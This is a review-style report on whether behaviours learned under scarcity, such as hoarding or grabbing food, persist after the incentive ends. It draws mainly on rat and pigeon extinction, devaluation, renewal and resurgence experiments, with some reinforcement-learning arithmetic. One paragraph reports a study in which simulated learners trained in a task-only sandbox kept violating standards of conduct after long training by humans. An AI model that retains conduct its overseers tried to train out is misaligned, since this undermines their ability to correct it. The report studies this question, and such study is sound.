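# Do behaviors learned under scarcity persist after the incentive disappears?

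## The question and the two readings

When food, money, territory or some other resource runs short, animals and people often become aggressive, hoard, or try to control the supply. Populations that live with shortage for many generations can evolve the same tendencies, and AI systems trained in simulated worlds with too few resources have learned comparable behavior. Scarcity here means that there is too little of a resource for everyone present to get what they need or what earns them reward. An incentive is whatever makes a behavior advantageous under given conditions. The question is what happens to the behavior after the shortage ends and the incentive disappears.

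In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) described a miser who perhaps learned thrift out of dire necessity and keeps amassing money long after the necessity has passed. The habit may even grow stronger over the years. Allport presented the miser as a familiar type rather than a studied case, and he left the origin of the thrift open, remarking that Freud would trace it to a sexual perversion. He also described a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea.

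Allport called what has happened to such people functional autonomy. A motive grows out of an earlier motive and then continues without it, as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He described any remaining bond between the two as "historical, not functional". He was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a short list of inborn instincts. In their view, a collector of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist and a mother of several children all drew on the same parental instinct.

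Allport acknowledged that Robert Woodworth had proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Dynamic Psychology* (1918). Woodworth distinguished mechanisms, the courses of behavior that bring about some adjustment, from drives, the processes that set mechanisms going. He held that a mechanism can become a drive. A person starts an activity out of hunger or fear, and the means becomes "an object of interest on its own account". William McDougall, the leading instinct theorist, objected that the most practiced skills should then have the most driving force, yet people walk, speak and dress for reasons quite external to those activities. Allport thought the objection good enough to require an amendment, and replied that only unfinished mechanisms drive behavior. On this account, people walk for its own sake only while they are learning to, and lasting interests last because nobody ever completes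 them. The pursuit of a fortune fits the amended rule because a fortune can always be larger.

A more damaging objection is that apparent autonomy may just be slow extinction. Extinction is the decline of a learned behavior that no longer earns a reward, and it can take a long time. Several of Allport's own cases are compatible with it. He cited an experiment in which Willard Olson applied collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, to rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the start, the ears showed no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. Allport conceded that the experiment did not show whether the habit was permanent. He also described shore molluscs that kept to the rhythm of the tide in a laboratory without tides, but only for several days. The vigor of a behavior does not show how long it will last, either. *Behavioral momentum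 and the Law of Effect* treats the two as separate quantities, comparing the rate of responding to a moving body's velocity and resistance to change to its mass.

Alternatively, the observer may have missed a reward that is still there. The miser's money may still give him security, or deference from relatives. It may also have become rewarding in itself. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpt from *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, the behaviorist B. F. Skinner calls money a generalized reinforcer and observes that it reinforces people even when they do not exchange it for anything. If the hoard still provides security, the original motive never lapsed and Allport was wrong about the miser. If money has become rewarding in itself, Skinner and Allport agree on nearly everything the miser does and disagree over whether to call the result a reward or a motive.

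### The instrumental and dispositional readings

This report uses two readings of persistent behavior. On the instrumental reading, the behavior is a means to a current payoff, and it stops once the agent (a rat, a person, a computer program, or anything else that chooses actions) learns that the payoff is gone. On the dispositional reading, the behavior has become a lasting tendency that no longer depends on the payoff for which the agent learned it. If a miser became convinced that poverty was not coming back, he would start spending on the instrumental reading but might keep hoarding on the dispositional one. A man who hoards because he has come to love money for itself counts as dispositional, because he learned thrift to protect himself against want, and that payoff no longer affects what he does.

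Between the two readings is a conditional disposition, a lasting tendency that shows only when its trigger is present. For example, someone who went hungry as a child might keep an ordinary larder for thirty years, then stockpile food at the first rumor of rationing. During those thirty years, no observer could have distinguished this person from a neighbor who had never gone hungry. The stockpiling alone doesn't prove a lasting disposition either, because renewed shortage also restores the incentive, and the neighbor may be stockpiling too. To establish a conditional disposition, we would need to show that the person who went hungry reacts sooner or more strongly than someone without that history who faces the same shortage.

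Persistence alone therefore settles very little, because an agent may carry on when its information is out of date. Outside a laboratory, a shortage can begin or end without any signal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) requires realistic tests of learning programs to include this possibility, by allowing a resource to become scarce unannounced in the middle of an agent's activity. Detecting the change is also central to an older account of extinction, the discrimination theory of Mowrer and Jones, which the textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* describes. According to this theory, an animal stops responding when it learns to tell the present situation, in which no rewards come, from the earlier one, in which they did. Until then, it is acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about its situation. Stopping is no more conclusive than persisting, since an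 agent that has stopped may start again when the shortage returns.

### How a learned value falls, and when it does not

A small piece of mathematics makes the point exact. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from the consequences of their actions, a reward is a number r that the agent receives after acting. A policy is the rule, learned or inherited, by which an agent chooses actions in each situation. Many agents base their policy on learned values: for each action the agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of the reward that the action brings. In its simplest form the estimate changes after every try by the rule

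Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the agent corrects with each update.

Suppose an agent has learned under scarcity that grabbing food is worth 1, and the reward for grabbing then drops to r = 0. Each try now multiplies the learned value by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the value after n tries is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.1 on the 22nd try. A faster learner with α = 0.5 reaches that point in 4 tries, and a slower one with α = 0.01 needs 230. All three agents follow the same rule, and none has any attachment to grabbing. But an experimenter who watched for only 20 tries would see one of them give up grabbing and might conclude that the other two had a disposition to grab.

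The rule changes an action's value only when the agent takes that action, so if the agent never tries grabbing again, the value of grabbing stays at 1. An agent can also keep separate values for separate situations. What it learned about grabbing during shortage then stays unchanged through any length of plenty and still applies when shortage returns. This is one simple way for a conditional disposition to arise.

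Partial forgetting has a similar effect. If the agent with α = 0.1 has an alternative that reliably gives a reward of 0.5, and it always chooses the action it values more, it stops grabbing after 7 unrewarded tries. By then the value of grabbing has dropped to about 0.48, and it stays there. If grabbing later gives a reward of 1 again and the agent returns to it, the value passes 0.9 after 16 tries, compared with 22 for an agent starting from zero. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings".

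The untried action can also be the peaceful one. An agent that learned under scarcity that any food it leaves will be taken will never leave any, so it will never find out that nobody takes it in times of plenty. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in simulated agents whose rewards the researchers had distorted during training to produce analogues of psychiatric disorders. When the researchers removed the distortion, avoidance persisted, while the behaviors that had depended on the distortion from moment to moment vanished. The safe policy kept working, so the agents never encountered the evidence that would have changed it. They had no special memory for trauma that could explain the result. An action can also go untried when there is no danger. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations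 without inference* (2026), agents that could reach a reward by two equally good routes settled on one and did not update the value of the other.

An observer can't easily tell avoidance that survives in this way from a fixed disposition. By the definitions above it is still instrumental, or at least nobody has shown otherwise, because the agent has not yet learned that the behavior no longer helps. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to make the agent try the alternative and then see whether it goes back to avoiding it.

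Memory can slow the adjustment even in an agent that tries everything. Some learning programs replay stored experience, so they keep training on the old conditions after those conditions have ended. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) followed simulated learners through 2,000 generations in a sandbox that rewarded only task completion and then 20,000 generations of learning from humans. At the end, a network that replayed its whole history still violated the standards of conduct with a probability of about 0.1. That is close to the sandbox's share of the learners' total experience, 2,000 generations in 22,000, and roughly what one would expect of an agent that weighs all of its past equally. In runs that put the humans first and the sandbox second, learners with the highest learning rate were already reversing at the first checkpoint, after 50 generations.

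### Four ways for an incentive to disappear

In the worked example, the reward simply stopped. Real shortages seldom end that way, and "the incentive disappears" can mean at least four things.

The resource may become plentiful. A hoarder's stores still feed it, so the reward for hoarding need not fall at all, but an animal with no stores now eats just as well. The value-update rule therefore does not discourage hoarding, which may continue as long as it takes little effort. Many people have this case in mind when they ask whether scarcity has lasting effects, but continued behavior is weaker evidence of a disposition here than in the other cases.

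The behavior may instead stop working, as when a lever no longer delivers food or a threat no longer drives anyone off. In that case r drops to zero and the arithmetic of extinction applies, provided the agent keeps trying.

In a third case, the behavior still works but the agent no longer wants what it brings, as when a rat that learned to work for food while hungry has just eaten its fill. The value it stored for working was learned while it was hungry, and won't fall until the rat earns the food again and finds it worth little. An animal that also knows which outcome its action produces can stop at once, and psychologists use this difference in a test called outcome devaluation.

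Finally, the rivals may change. They may leave, strangers may replace them, or the same rivals may stop fighting. What an individual gains by grabbing depends on what the others do, and they can keep grabbing after the food supply recovers. An individual that stopped alone would then still lose its share, so its continued grabbing reflects its rivals' current behavior and need not be left over from the famine.

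Allport's examples mix these cases. His miser and his banker now have plenty. He also cites rats that perform a habit learned while hungry "even when fed to repletion," when they no longer want the reward. His factory workers keep up a faster pace after their employer withdraws a special incentive, so their extra effort is no longer rewarded. Another group of rats kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after learning a short one. They fit none of the four cases, because the old path still led to the goal and had merely become the worse choice. All these behaviors persisted, but an explanation that fits the sated rats may not apply to the miser.

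One reason to keep such changes apart is that a learning program can recover from one much better than from another. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested learning programs on several kinds of mid-run change. When the researchers flipped the sign of the reward, so that what had been good became bad, A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, recovered to a normalized score close to one. When they reversed its observations instead, it ended at 0.326.

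### Learning, development and selection

So far the agent has been an individual that learns from its own rewards. Scarcity can also act more slowly, through evolution, which changes what "payoff" and "persistence" mean. In the textbook chapter *Reward and Punishment*, good and bad correspond to reward and punishment for the behavior of an individual animal, but to Darwinian fitness for evolutionary adaptation, which is roughly the success of an animal and its relatives in leaving descendants.

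Learning happens within a lifetime, over minutes or years, and further learning can in principle undo it. Early development also happens within a lifetime, but a shortage while the body and brain are still growing may change how the adult responds to food or rivals in general. For example, an adult that hoards after a hungry infancy may never have been rewarded for hoarding. There may then be no particular learned response for later experience to extinguish.

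Selection does not require any individual to learn. If aggressive animals leave more offspring over many lean generations, their descendants may be aggressive even if they have eaten well since birth. When food becomes plentiful, aggression loses its advantage, but selection against it or chance still takes generations to remove it from the population. In each animal, such a trait is a disposition from the start, though it can be conditional. An animal may inherit a tendency to fight when food is short and otherwise leave its neighbors alone.

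Trained AI systems are learners while their training continues. Once the developers switch learning off, the policy is frozen. It may still respond to signs of plenty if it was trained to, but it cannot learn that a payoff has gone, so its values stay the same after 22 unrewarded tries or 22,000.

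## Rats trained hungry and tested when full

Experimenters can start and end a food shortage for a rat within a day. They keep the rat hungry, teach it to press a lever for food, and then let it eat until it is full. Psychologists have run versions of this experiment since the early 1980s, mostly on rats working alone, so the results bear directly on hunger and thirst and only indirectly on fighting or hoarding. The experiments matter here because they include a test that can distinguish an animal that no longer takes the outcome of its action into account from one that is acting on out-of-date information.

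### The outcome devaluation test

An animal can press a lever as a goal-directed action or out of habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes goal-directed actions as those an animal performs because it remembers and values the goal. A habit is a response that the situation triggers without the animal having the goal in mind.

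A goal-directed animal in effect computes the value of an action from two things it knows:

value of pressing = chance that a press brings food × worth of the food in the animal's present state

Suppose half of all presses bring a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0.1 to a full one. Pressing is then worth 0.5 when the rat is hungry and 0.05 when it is full. This value falls even if the rat doesn't touch the lever in between. A habit is more like the stored values described in the previous section, which change only when the animal tries the action again.

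In an outcome devaluation test, a hungry animal first learns to press a lever for a particular food. The experimenter then makes that food unwanted while the lever is out of reach, either by letting the animal eat its fill of it or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the animal returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

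If the lever still delivered pellets in the last step, a rat pressing from habit would taste pellets it now dislikes and soon learn to press less. It would then look just like a goal-directed rat. When food is withheld, a rat can press less than its companions only by combining two facts it learned at different times: the lever brings pellets, and pellets are no longer worth having. But withholding food also makes every rat press less as the test goes on, so experimenters keep the test short and compare the rats with others that still want the food and are also tested without pellets.

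The 2026 study *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* used the satiety version. Each mouse had unlimited access for an hour to the pellets it had worked for, then five minutes with the lever but no pellets. On another day, it filled up on ordinary grain before the test. Since the mouse was full both times, if it pressed less after the pellets than after the grain, it was responding to the pellets' lower value.

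According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first result with the nausea method in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some then repeatedly became ill after eating the pellets, while others had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the lever no longer delivered pellets, the rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the others. Reward had therefore done more than strengthen a response, because the rats knew that pressing produced pellets.

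### Full rats that have not eaten the food while full

Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained to work for food while hungry often keep working for it when full. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) describe the experiment in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. Before training, half of the rats ate some food pellets when they were not hungry. All the rats then learned, while hungry, to press a lever for those pellets. After the last session, Balleine gave half of each group unlimited food in their home cages and kept the others hungry. He then tested the rats at the lever without giving them pellets. Full rats pressed as often as hungry rats unless they had eaten the pellets while full before training, in which case they pressed less.

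The persistent rats lacked what Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning. In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), they argued that hunger does not directly raise or lower the value of a learned action. The animal has to learn what a food is worth in a given state by eating it in that state. Until then, it relies on the value it already has. A rat that has never eaten a pellet while full still applies the formula above correctly, but with an outdated pellet value of 1, so it still values pressing at 0.5.

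Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst, using 32 rats in four equal groups. For six days every rat alternated between thirst and free access to water. On three of those days it could drink a flavored sugar or starch solution for half an hour. For some groups these were thirsty days, and for others they were sated days. All the rats then learned to press for the solution while thirsty. The table shows presses in each of two later sessions as a percentage of those in the last training session.

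| First drank the solution when | State at the test | Lever delivers nothing | Lever delivers the solution again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% | 77% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

The sated rats that had drunk the solution only when thirsty kept pressing at their full training rate. They pressed more than the thirsty rats, but with eight animals per group the difference was not statistically reliable. The statistical support for incentive learning came from comparing the group at 40% with the other three combined. Much of that contrast is due to the group at 107%, and the gap between 40% and the thirsty rats' 53% is modest. The uninformed rats' persistence is therefore clearer in these data than the size of the drop produced by prior tasting.

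The last column shows pressing after the lever began to deliver the solution again. Three groups pressed more than they had when it delivered nothing, but the uninformed sated rats pressed less, presumably because they learned by drinking the solution how little they now wanted it. Half an hour of contact with it brought their pressing close to that of the other sated group, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to press.

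To rule out the possibility that the sated rats had simply found the whole box less exciting, Lopez and colleagues trained 36 more rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another. Each rat had previously drunk one of the solutions when sated and the other when thirsty. When the rats were sated and could use both the lever and the chain, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned the solution they had drunk when sated. The box was the same for both actions, so the rats must have been using what they knew about each action's outcome.

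An animal can be slow to respond to the start of a shortage, as well as to the end of one, because it has not yet tried the reward in its new state. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that had all the water they wanted and then made some of them thirsty. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had already drunk the solution when thirsty. Balleine had found the same with food. Once an animal has tried the food both hungry and full, it has a value for each state, and its effort can rise and fall with its hunger without further learning. This is instrumental behavior, because the food is worth more to a hungry animal, although it looks like a conditional disposition.

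When a shortage ends, an abundance of other food can keep a goal-directed animal from learning that the food it worked for is now worth less. Suppose a rat learned to work hard for one kind of grain during a lean season, and other food then becomes abundant. If the rat fills up on the other food, it may not eat the grain on a full stomach for some time, and until it does, its effort for the grain need not fall. Balleine's rats were in this position because they filled up on their ordinary food in the home cage. In the usual satiety test, the animal fills up on the food it worked for, and so learns its new value. The two methods can therefore give opposite results, even though both end the animal's hunger.

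Long experience of eating while hungry slows rats' adjustment to being full. After extended training, rats that had eaten some pellets while full kept pressing as if they had not, and they pressed less only after the experimenters let them eat more pellets while full. The number of pellets they had eaten while hungry mattered more than the number of times they had pressed. This fits an animal revising a well-supported estimate of what food is worth. If pressing had become a habit, the number of presses would probably have mattered more.

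*On the origin of the reward function* (2025) draws on Balleine's experiment to discuss where rewards come from. The appeal of food may be innate, but the animal still has to learn in which states food is worth having. This claim is too strong if it is meant to cover every response to food, because some responses clearly do not fit it.

### Actions close to the food and far from it

Incentive learning also appears when illness makes the food unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats earned sucrose for a single session and were then made ill with one injection of lithium chloride. The rats pressed less in a later test only if they had drunk sucrose again before it and found it disgusting. Robert Rescorla questioned whether this step was necessary. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods was paired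 with illness once, they cut back on the action that had earned it, without tasting it again.

A small plastic flap seems to explain the disagreement. In Balleine and Dickinson's boxes, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push open the flap to reach the food, while Rescorla's boxes had no flap. Balleine and Dickinson found that flap pushing fell immediately after illness or a change in hunger, without the rat having to taste the food again. When they removed the flap, lever pressing became directly sensitive to hunger too. Apparently the last action before the food adjusts immediately, while earlier actions change only after the rat has tasted the food again.

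Balleine and colleagues tested this with 16 thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half of the rats became ill right after the session and half six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats that had become ill right away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much. In another experiment, every rat became ill after the session, and some then drank sucrose again. Those rats performed the first action less as well.

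Dickinson has described the same thing happening to him on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was near the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

Dickinson and Balleine explain this with two processes. Signals closely tied to food, such as its smell or the sight of the place where it appears, attract an animal or not depending on its present need, even if it has never had the food in that state. But the animal has to learn the value that guides actions further removed from the food. An experiment with salt shows how quickly a signal's effect can change. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge's rats had learned to avoid a metal stick that appeared before a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When drugs gave the rats a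 craving for salt, which they had never felt before, they went straight to the stick and gnawed at it.

This means that the parts of a behavioral sequence may lapse at different times after a shortage ends. An animal may keep traveling to a food source, or working to get access to it, and then turn away from the food. Whether the behavior seems to have outlasted the shortage therefore depends on whether an observer counts trips or measures the food eaten.

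### When practice produces a habit

None of the persistence described so far requires a habit, but in 1982 Adams reported a kind that seems to. Rats earned either 100 or 500 pellets by pressing a lever before the pellets became associated with illness. When the lever no longer delivered pellets, the rats that had earned 100 pressed it less. Those that had earned 500 would no longer eat the pellets, but they pressed as much as rats that had not learned to associate the pellets with illness. On the standard account, which grew out of this result, repetition gradually turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

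Dickinson linked the change to how much food depends on effort. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as much. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra food. Dickinson argued that a rat stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a link between how hard it works and how much it gets. With long practice on an interval schedule, its rates of pressing and eating become steady, and it gradually stops experiencing that link.

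Ratio schedules keep some animals goal-directed for a long time. In Vandaele and colleagues' *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), ten rats earned sucrose with every fifth press of a lever that was always present. They still adjusted their pressing to the sucrose's current value after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. Garr and colleagues also reported in 2021 that rats stayed goal-directed after extended training on a ratio schedule. Adams's result thus doesn't hold for practice in general. The number of presses per reward doesn't determine the outcome by itself either, because other rats in Vandaele and colleagues' experiments also got sucrose for the fifth press and quickly formed a habit. Their lever entered the box at the start of each trial and withdrew when the reward came.

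Bouton proposes that a rat forms a habit when it can count on the reward and so stops attending to what it is doing. Ordinary training with a lever that is always available can produce a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But rats that Bouton's group trained to press only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. Only about half of those tones brought a reward. When the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring at least one, and kept the total number of rewards equal, the rats formed a habit. However, when the signal was the arrival of the lever itself, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was reliable.

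The rate of reward also matters. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) trained rats for 15 sessions on two levers, presented alternately, that each delivered a different food. For one group, a reward became available every 15 seconds on average, and for another the interval rose to 90 seconds. After one food was paired with nausea, the 90-second group pressed less for it, but the 15-second group did not. The 15-second group had also received many more rewards in total, so a second experiment gave one group few rewards at the fast rate and another group many rewards at the slow rate. Both groups remained goal-directed. In these rats, habits formed only when rewards were both numerous and frequent.

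If Bouton's and Hu's results carry over to real shortages, they count against the common intuition that scarcity builds lasting habits. Shortage usually makes rewards rare and uncertain, and under those conditions the rats kept tracking what their actions were worth. They formed habits when rewards were frequent and dependable. The comparison calls for caution, because all of these rats were hungry and the experimenters varied only how often and how dependably pressing was rewarded.

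In a 2020 study by Garr and colleagues, rats trained moderately on a single lever ignored the drop in the food's value if they were on a lean schedule, but responded to it if they were on a richer one. With more training the lean group became goal-directed, the reverse of the order the standard account predicts. Garr and colleagues suggest that a rat with few rewards takes longer to learn what each action brings. Hu and colleagues think their own lean group might also have looked habitual if they had tested it before it had earned about 470 rewards. A rat can therefore ignore the change in value because it knows too little about the action, as well as because it has practiced the action too much.

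### Overtraining in people

Habits are harder to produce in the laboratory in people than in rats. When de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reviewed the field in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), only one published experiment had succeeded. Its 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had practiced for three days kept responding for the unwanted snack more than those who had practiced for one day.

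De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that more practice produces more habit, and failed each time. Two attempts repeated the snack experiment with at least 24 people per group, more than the original had. In another, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, some with 2 trials for each warning signal and others with 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to that side. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected side.

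The students got immediately from the announcement the kind of information that Balleine's rats could get only by eating. Speech may well be one reason why people can drop a pointless action sooner than rats do. But the failures are weaker evidence about a miser or a lifelong hoarder than they may seem. Thirty-three trials are very few compared with years of daily repetition, and a student who has just heard that the shocks have stopped is already paying attention to the change.

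The failures also affect how to interpret persistence in patients. In earlier versions of the shock task, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept trying to avoid a disconnected shock more often than other participants did, which researchers took as a sign of overactive habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test measures only the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so weak goal-directed control would give the same result, and they think their findings favor that explanation. Collins and coworkers at Berkeley, who also note how few experiments show inflexibility from overtraining, have designed a new task that mixes much-practiced and little-practiced situations, so that participants think about their goal between trials and act more automatically within them.

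### What a change of place does to a habit

Even after a rat has formed a well-established habit, goal-directed control can return. This happens when the rat receives unexpected rewards or finds the lever in a different box. A change of surroundings also weakens habits more than it weakens goal-directed actions. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control in the place where the habit formed but leaves the underlying knowledge intact, much as extinction suppresses a response without erasing it. He therefore argues against a recent mathematical model that assumes habit learning erases an action's link to its goal.

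A rat that has formed a habit under hunger might therefore keep working for food when full in its old box but cut back in a new one. If it were tested only in the old box, the change would seem permanent. If the comparison with extinction is right, the habit should also reappear when the rat returns to the old box. The habit would then be a conditional disposition, triggered by a place rather than by a renewed shortage.

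The best evidence in this work for the dispositional reading comes from overtrained rats that work for food they would refuse, since the food's current value no longer controls their pressing. Balleine's full rats press just as persistently, but they support the instrumental reading because eating the food while full is enough to change their behavior. The evidence for incentive learning also comes from both hunger and thirst and from shifts in both directions, whereas overtraining produces habits under only some schedules. A rat that keeps pressing after its hunger has ended is therefore weak evidence of a disposition unless it has already eaten the food while full. Even habits that pass this test have not been shown to last through a season of plenty, because the tests took about half an hour or less, usually within days of training.

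## What happens when a learned behavior stops paying

Feeding a rat until it is full reduces the value of a food pellet to it. In an extinction experiment, the rat stays hungry and still wants the food, but pressing the lever no longer delivers any.

Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained 32 hungry rats to press a lever that delivered a pellet about every 30 seconds. Each rat had five daily half-hour training sessions in one of two kinds of box, which looked and smelled different. The rats then had four sessions without pellets, half of them in the box where they had learned to press and half in the other kind. Pressing fell steeply in both groups.

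On the last day the rats spent ten minutes in each box, still without pellets. Rats that had learned to press in one box and stopped in the other pressed more than ten times as much in the box where they had learned. Rats that had learned and stopped in the same box pressed 67% more in the other one, although pressing had never produced pellets there. All 32 rats pressed more outside the box in which they had stopped. Psychologists call this return of a behavior in different surroundings renewal. In a second experiment, rats that had twelve sessions without pellets pressed less overall than rats that had four, but the extra sessions did not measurably weaken renewal.

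### Why extinction does not erase a behavior

The simple value-update rule cannot produce renewal, because it would bring the value of pressing close to zero and leave nothing to recover. *The computational nature of memory modification* identifies the prediction that extinction is unlearning as the main weakness of a large class of learning models. On another account, the animal forms a new memory that pressing brings nothing, which competes with the older memory that pressing brings food. The surroundings help determine which memory controls the animal's behavior.

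An agent that keeps a separate value for each box comes closer to the rats' behavior, but it would have no reason to press, as the rats did, in a box where pressing had never been rewarded. The rats' learning from reward carried over to other surroundings better than their learning from its absence. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, describe the same asymmetry in fear learning. They also describe a simulated animal whose neural network replayed stored experience. It showed renewal without being programmed to or told that its surroundings had changed, but showed none without the replay.

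A behavior that has stopped can return with time alone, an effect called spontaneous recovery. In a classic experiment, dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome that preceded meat powder, and stopped when the powder no longer came. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made them salivate again. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* cites an experiment in which different groups of rats waited 0 to 14 days after extinction of a learned fear. The longer they had waited, the more fear they showed. Anselme and Güntürkün report that rats' responses have recovered even after more than a hundred rounds of extinction, though each recovery tends to be weaker than the one before.

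A single reward can also restart a behavior. Rats that had learned to work for cocaine, and had stopped because it no longer came, started again after one injection. When a behavior starts paying again, animals also usually relearn it much faster than they first learned it, according to *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*. The value-update rule produces this faster relearning only if the value has not fallen all the way. Faster relearning after a behavior has stopped completely therefore suggests that the animal has kept something its behavior no longer shows.

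Anselme and Güntürkün argue that keeping a learned behavior after its reward stops is useful, because a food source that has run out often refills. Hummingbirds and bumblebees remember how long ago they visited a flower and time their return to it. Anselme and Güntürkün see an animal that tries an old behavior again as checking whether conditions have changed back, which takes little effort and may bring a large reward. They concede that the evidence in the wild is less clear for renewal than for some other effects, since nightfall or a predator affects an animal directly, while the smell of a laboratory box has no importance until the animal learns what it signals.

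### When the replacement stops paying too

An abandoned behavior can also return when the behavior that replaced it is no longer rewarded, which psychologists call resurgence. Epstein (1985), in *Extinction-Induced Resurgence*, describes a pigeon with three lit keys to peck. At first it got food about once a minute for pecking the right key. Epstein then moved the reward to the center key, and by the tenth hour-long session the pigeon had stopped pecking the right one. When he withheld all food, the pigeon kept pecking the center key for about 40 minutes. As that pecking slowed, it went back to the right key and pecked it nearly 900 times in 20 minutes. It pecked the left key, which had never produced food, only seven times in the whole hour. The pigeon's history with the right key explains this difference, whereas general agitation would not, because neither key produced food at the time.

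An old behavior can return even after long experience with its replacement. *Context Change Explains Resurgence After the Extinction of Operant Behavior* (Trask, Schepers and Bouton, 2015) reviews an experiment by Winterbauer, Lucke and Bouton in which rats learned to press a lever for food, then had 4, 12 or 36 sessions in which only a new lever delivered it. When the new lever stopped delivering food too, all three groups returned to the old lever to the same extent. Schedules that produced more pressing during the original training led to more of this resurgence.

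In another experiment, rats pressed the old lever 597 times on average, without reward, in the first session with the new lever, and later showed strong resurgence. This suggests that resurgence doesn't happen just because the new lever keeps rats too busy to find out that the old one has stopped working. Trask and colleagues propose that resurgence is a kind of renewal. In their view, the rats learn that the old lever is useless while food is arriving from elsewhere, and when that food stops, they are no longer in the situation in which they learned it.

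Bouton and Trask (2015) tested this idea with two experiments in *Role of the discriminative properties of the reinforcer in resurgence*. In one, the new lever delivered a pellet every 30, 60, 90 or 120 seconds on average, depending on the group. Only the rats on the two richest schedules went back to the old lever when the pellets stopped. In the other, the two levers had delivered different foods. Free deliveries of the new lever's food during the test prevented resurgence, but free deliveries of the old lever's food did not. A rival theory holds that the replacement reward both disrupts and strengthens the old behavior. This theory also predicts less resurgence after leaner rewards, but not that the kind of food will matter.

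If this carries over to real shortages, a period of plenty may prepare an animal poorly for the next shortage. An animal that stopped grabbing food while foraging went well would have learned to hold back only in times of plenty. When foraging failed, it might start grabbing again before it had any evidence that grabbing worked. Some experience of failed foraging during the good period should help. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) note in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* that resurgence is weaker in subjects that have had sessions both with and without the replacement reward. The result with 36 sessions also came from a generous schedule, with food for every tenth press, and the amount of practice may matter more when the replacement behavior earns little food.

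### Hunger and fullness as surroundings

An animal's bodily state can act as a context for learning, just as the box it is trained in can. In *Hunger as a Context*, Schepers and Bouton (2017) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose or sweet, fatty pellets while they were full, then stopped the treats while the rats were hungry. *Feeling Sated Can Become a Cue to Eat More*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a version in which 32 rats had 12 daily sessions with treats while full and four days without treats while hungry. Afterwards, they pressed far more when full than when hungry. Appetite cannot explain this, since hungry rats should want the food at least as much. The rats had learned that pressing brought treats when they were full but not when they were hungry.

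Rats that had learned to press and then stopped pressing while hungry did not start again when they were full. In the experiments that changed boxes, leaving the box where pressing had stopped producing food was enough to bring back some pressing. Here, the rats apparently had to return to the state, hungry or full, in which pressing had produced food. Alternatively, fullness may have reduced their interest in food enough to hide a weak return of pressing.

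If an animal learns to grab food in a famine and stops in a time of plenty, its return to grabbing in the next famine would be hard to interpret, because hunger also makes food worth more. *Motivational State-Dependent Renewal of Operant Responding under Food and Water Deprivation States* describes a similar sequence in mice. Some mice learned a response after a day without food and others after a day without water, and each group then went through extinction in the other state. The response came back more strongly in the state in which the mice had learned it. This result fits the idea that hunger and thirst serve as context, but each state can also change how much the animal wants the reward.

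### Why unreliable rewards slow extinction

Under scarcity, effort often succeeds only some of the time. Once rewards stop, animals that were rewarded only sometimes usually persist longer than those rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and according to *Affective–associative two-process theory* they have studied it since the 1940s.

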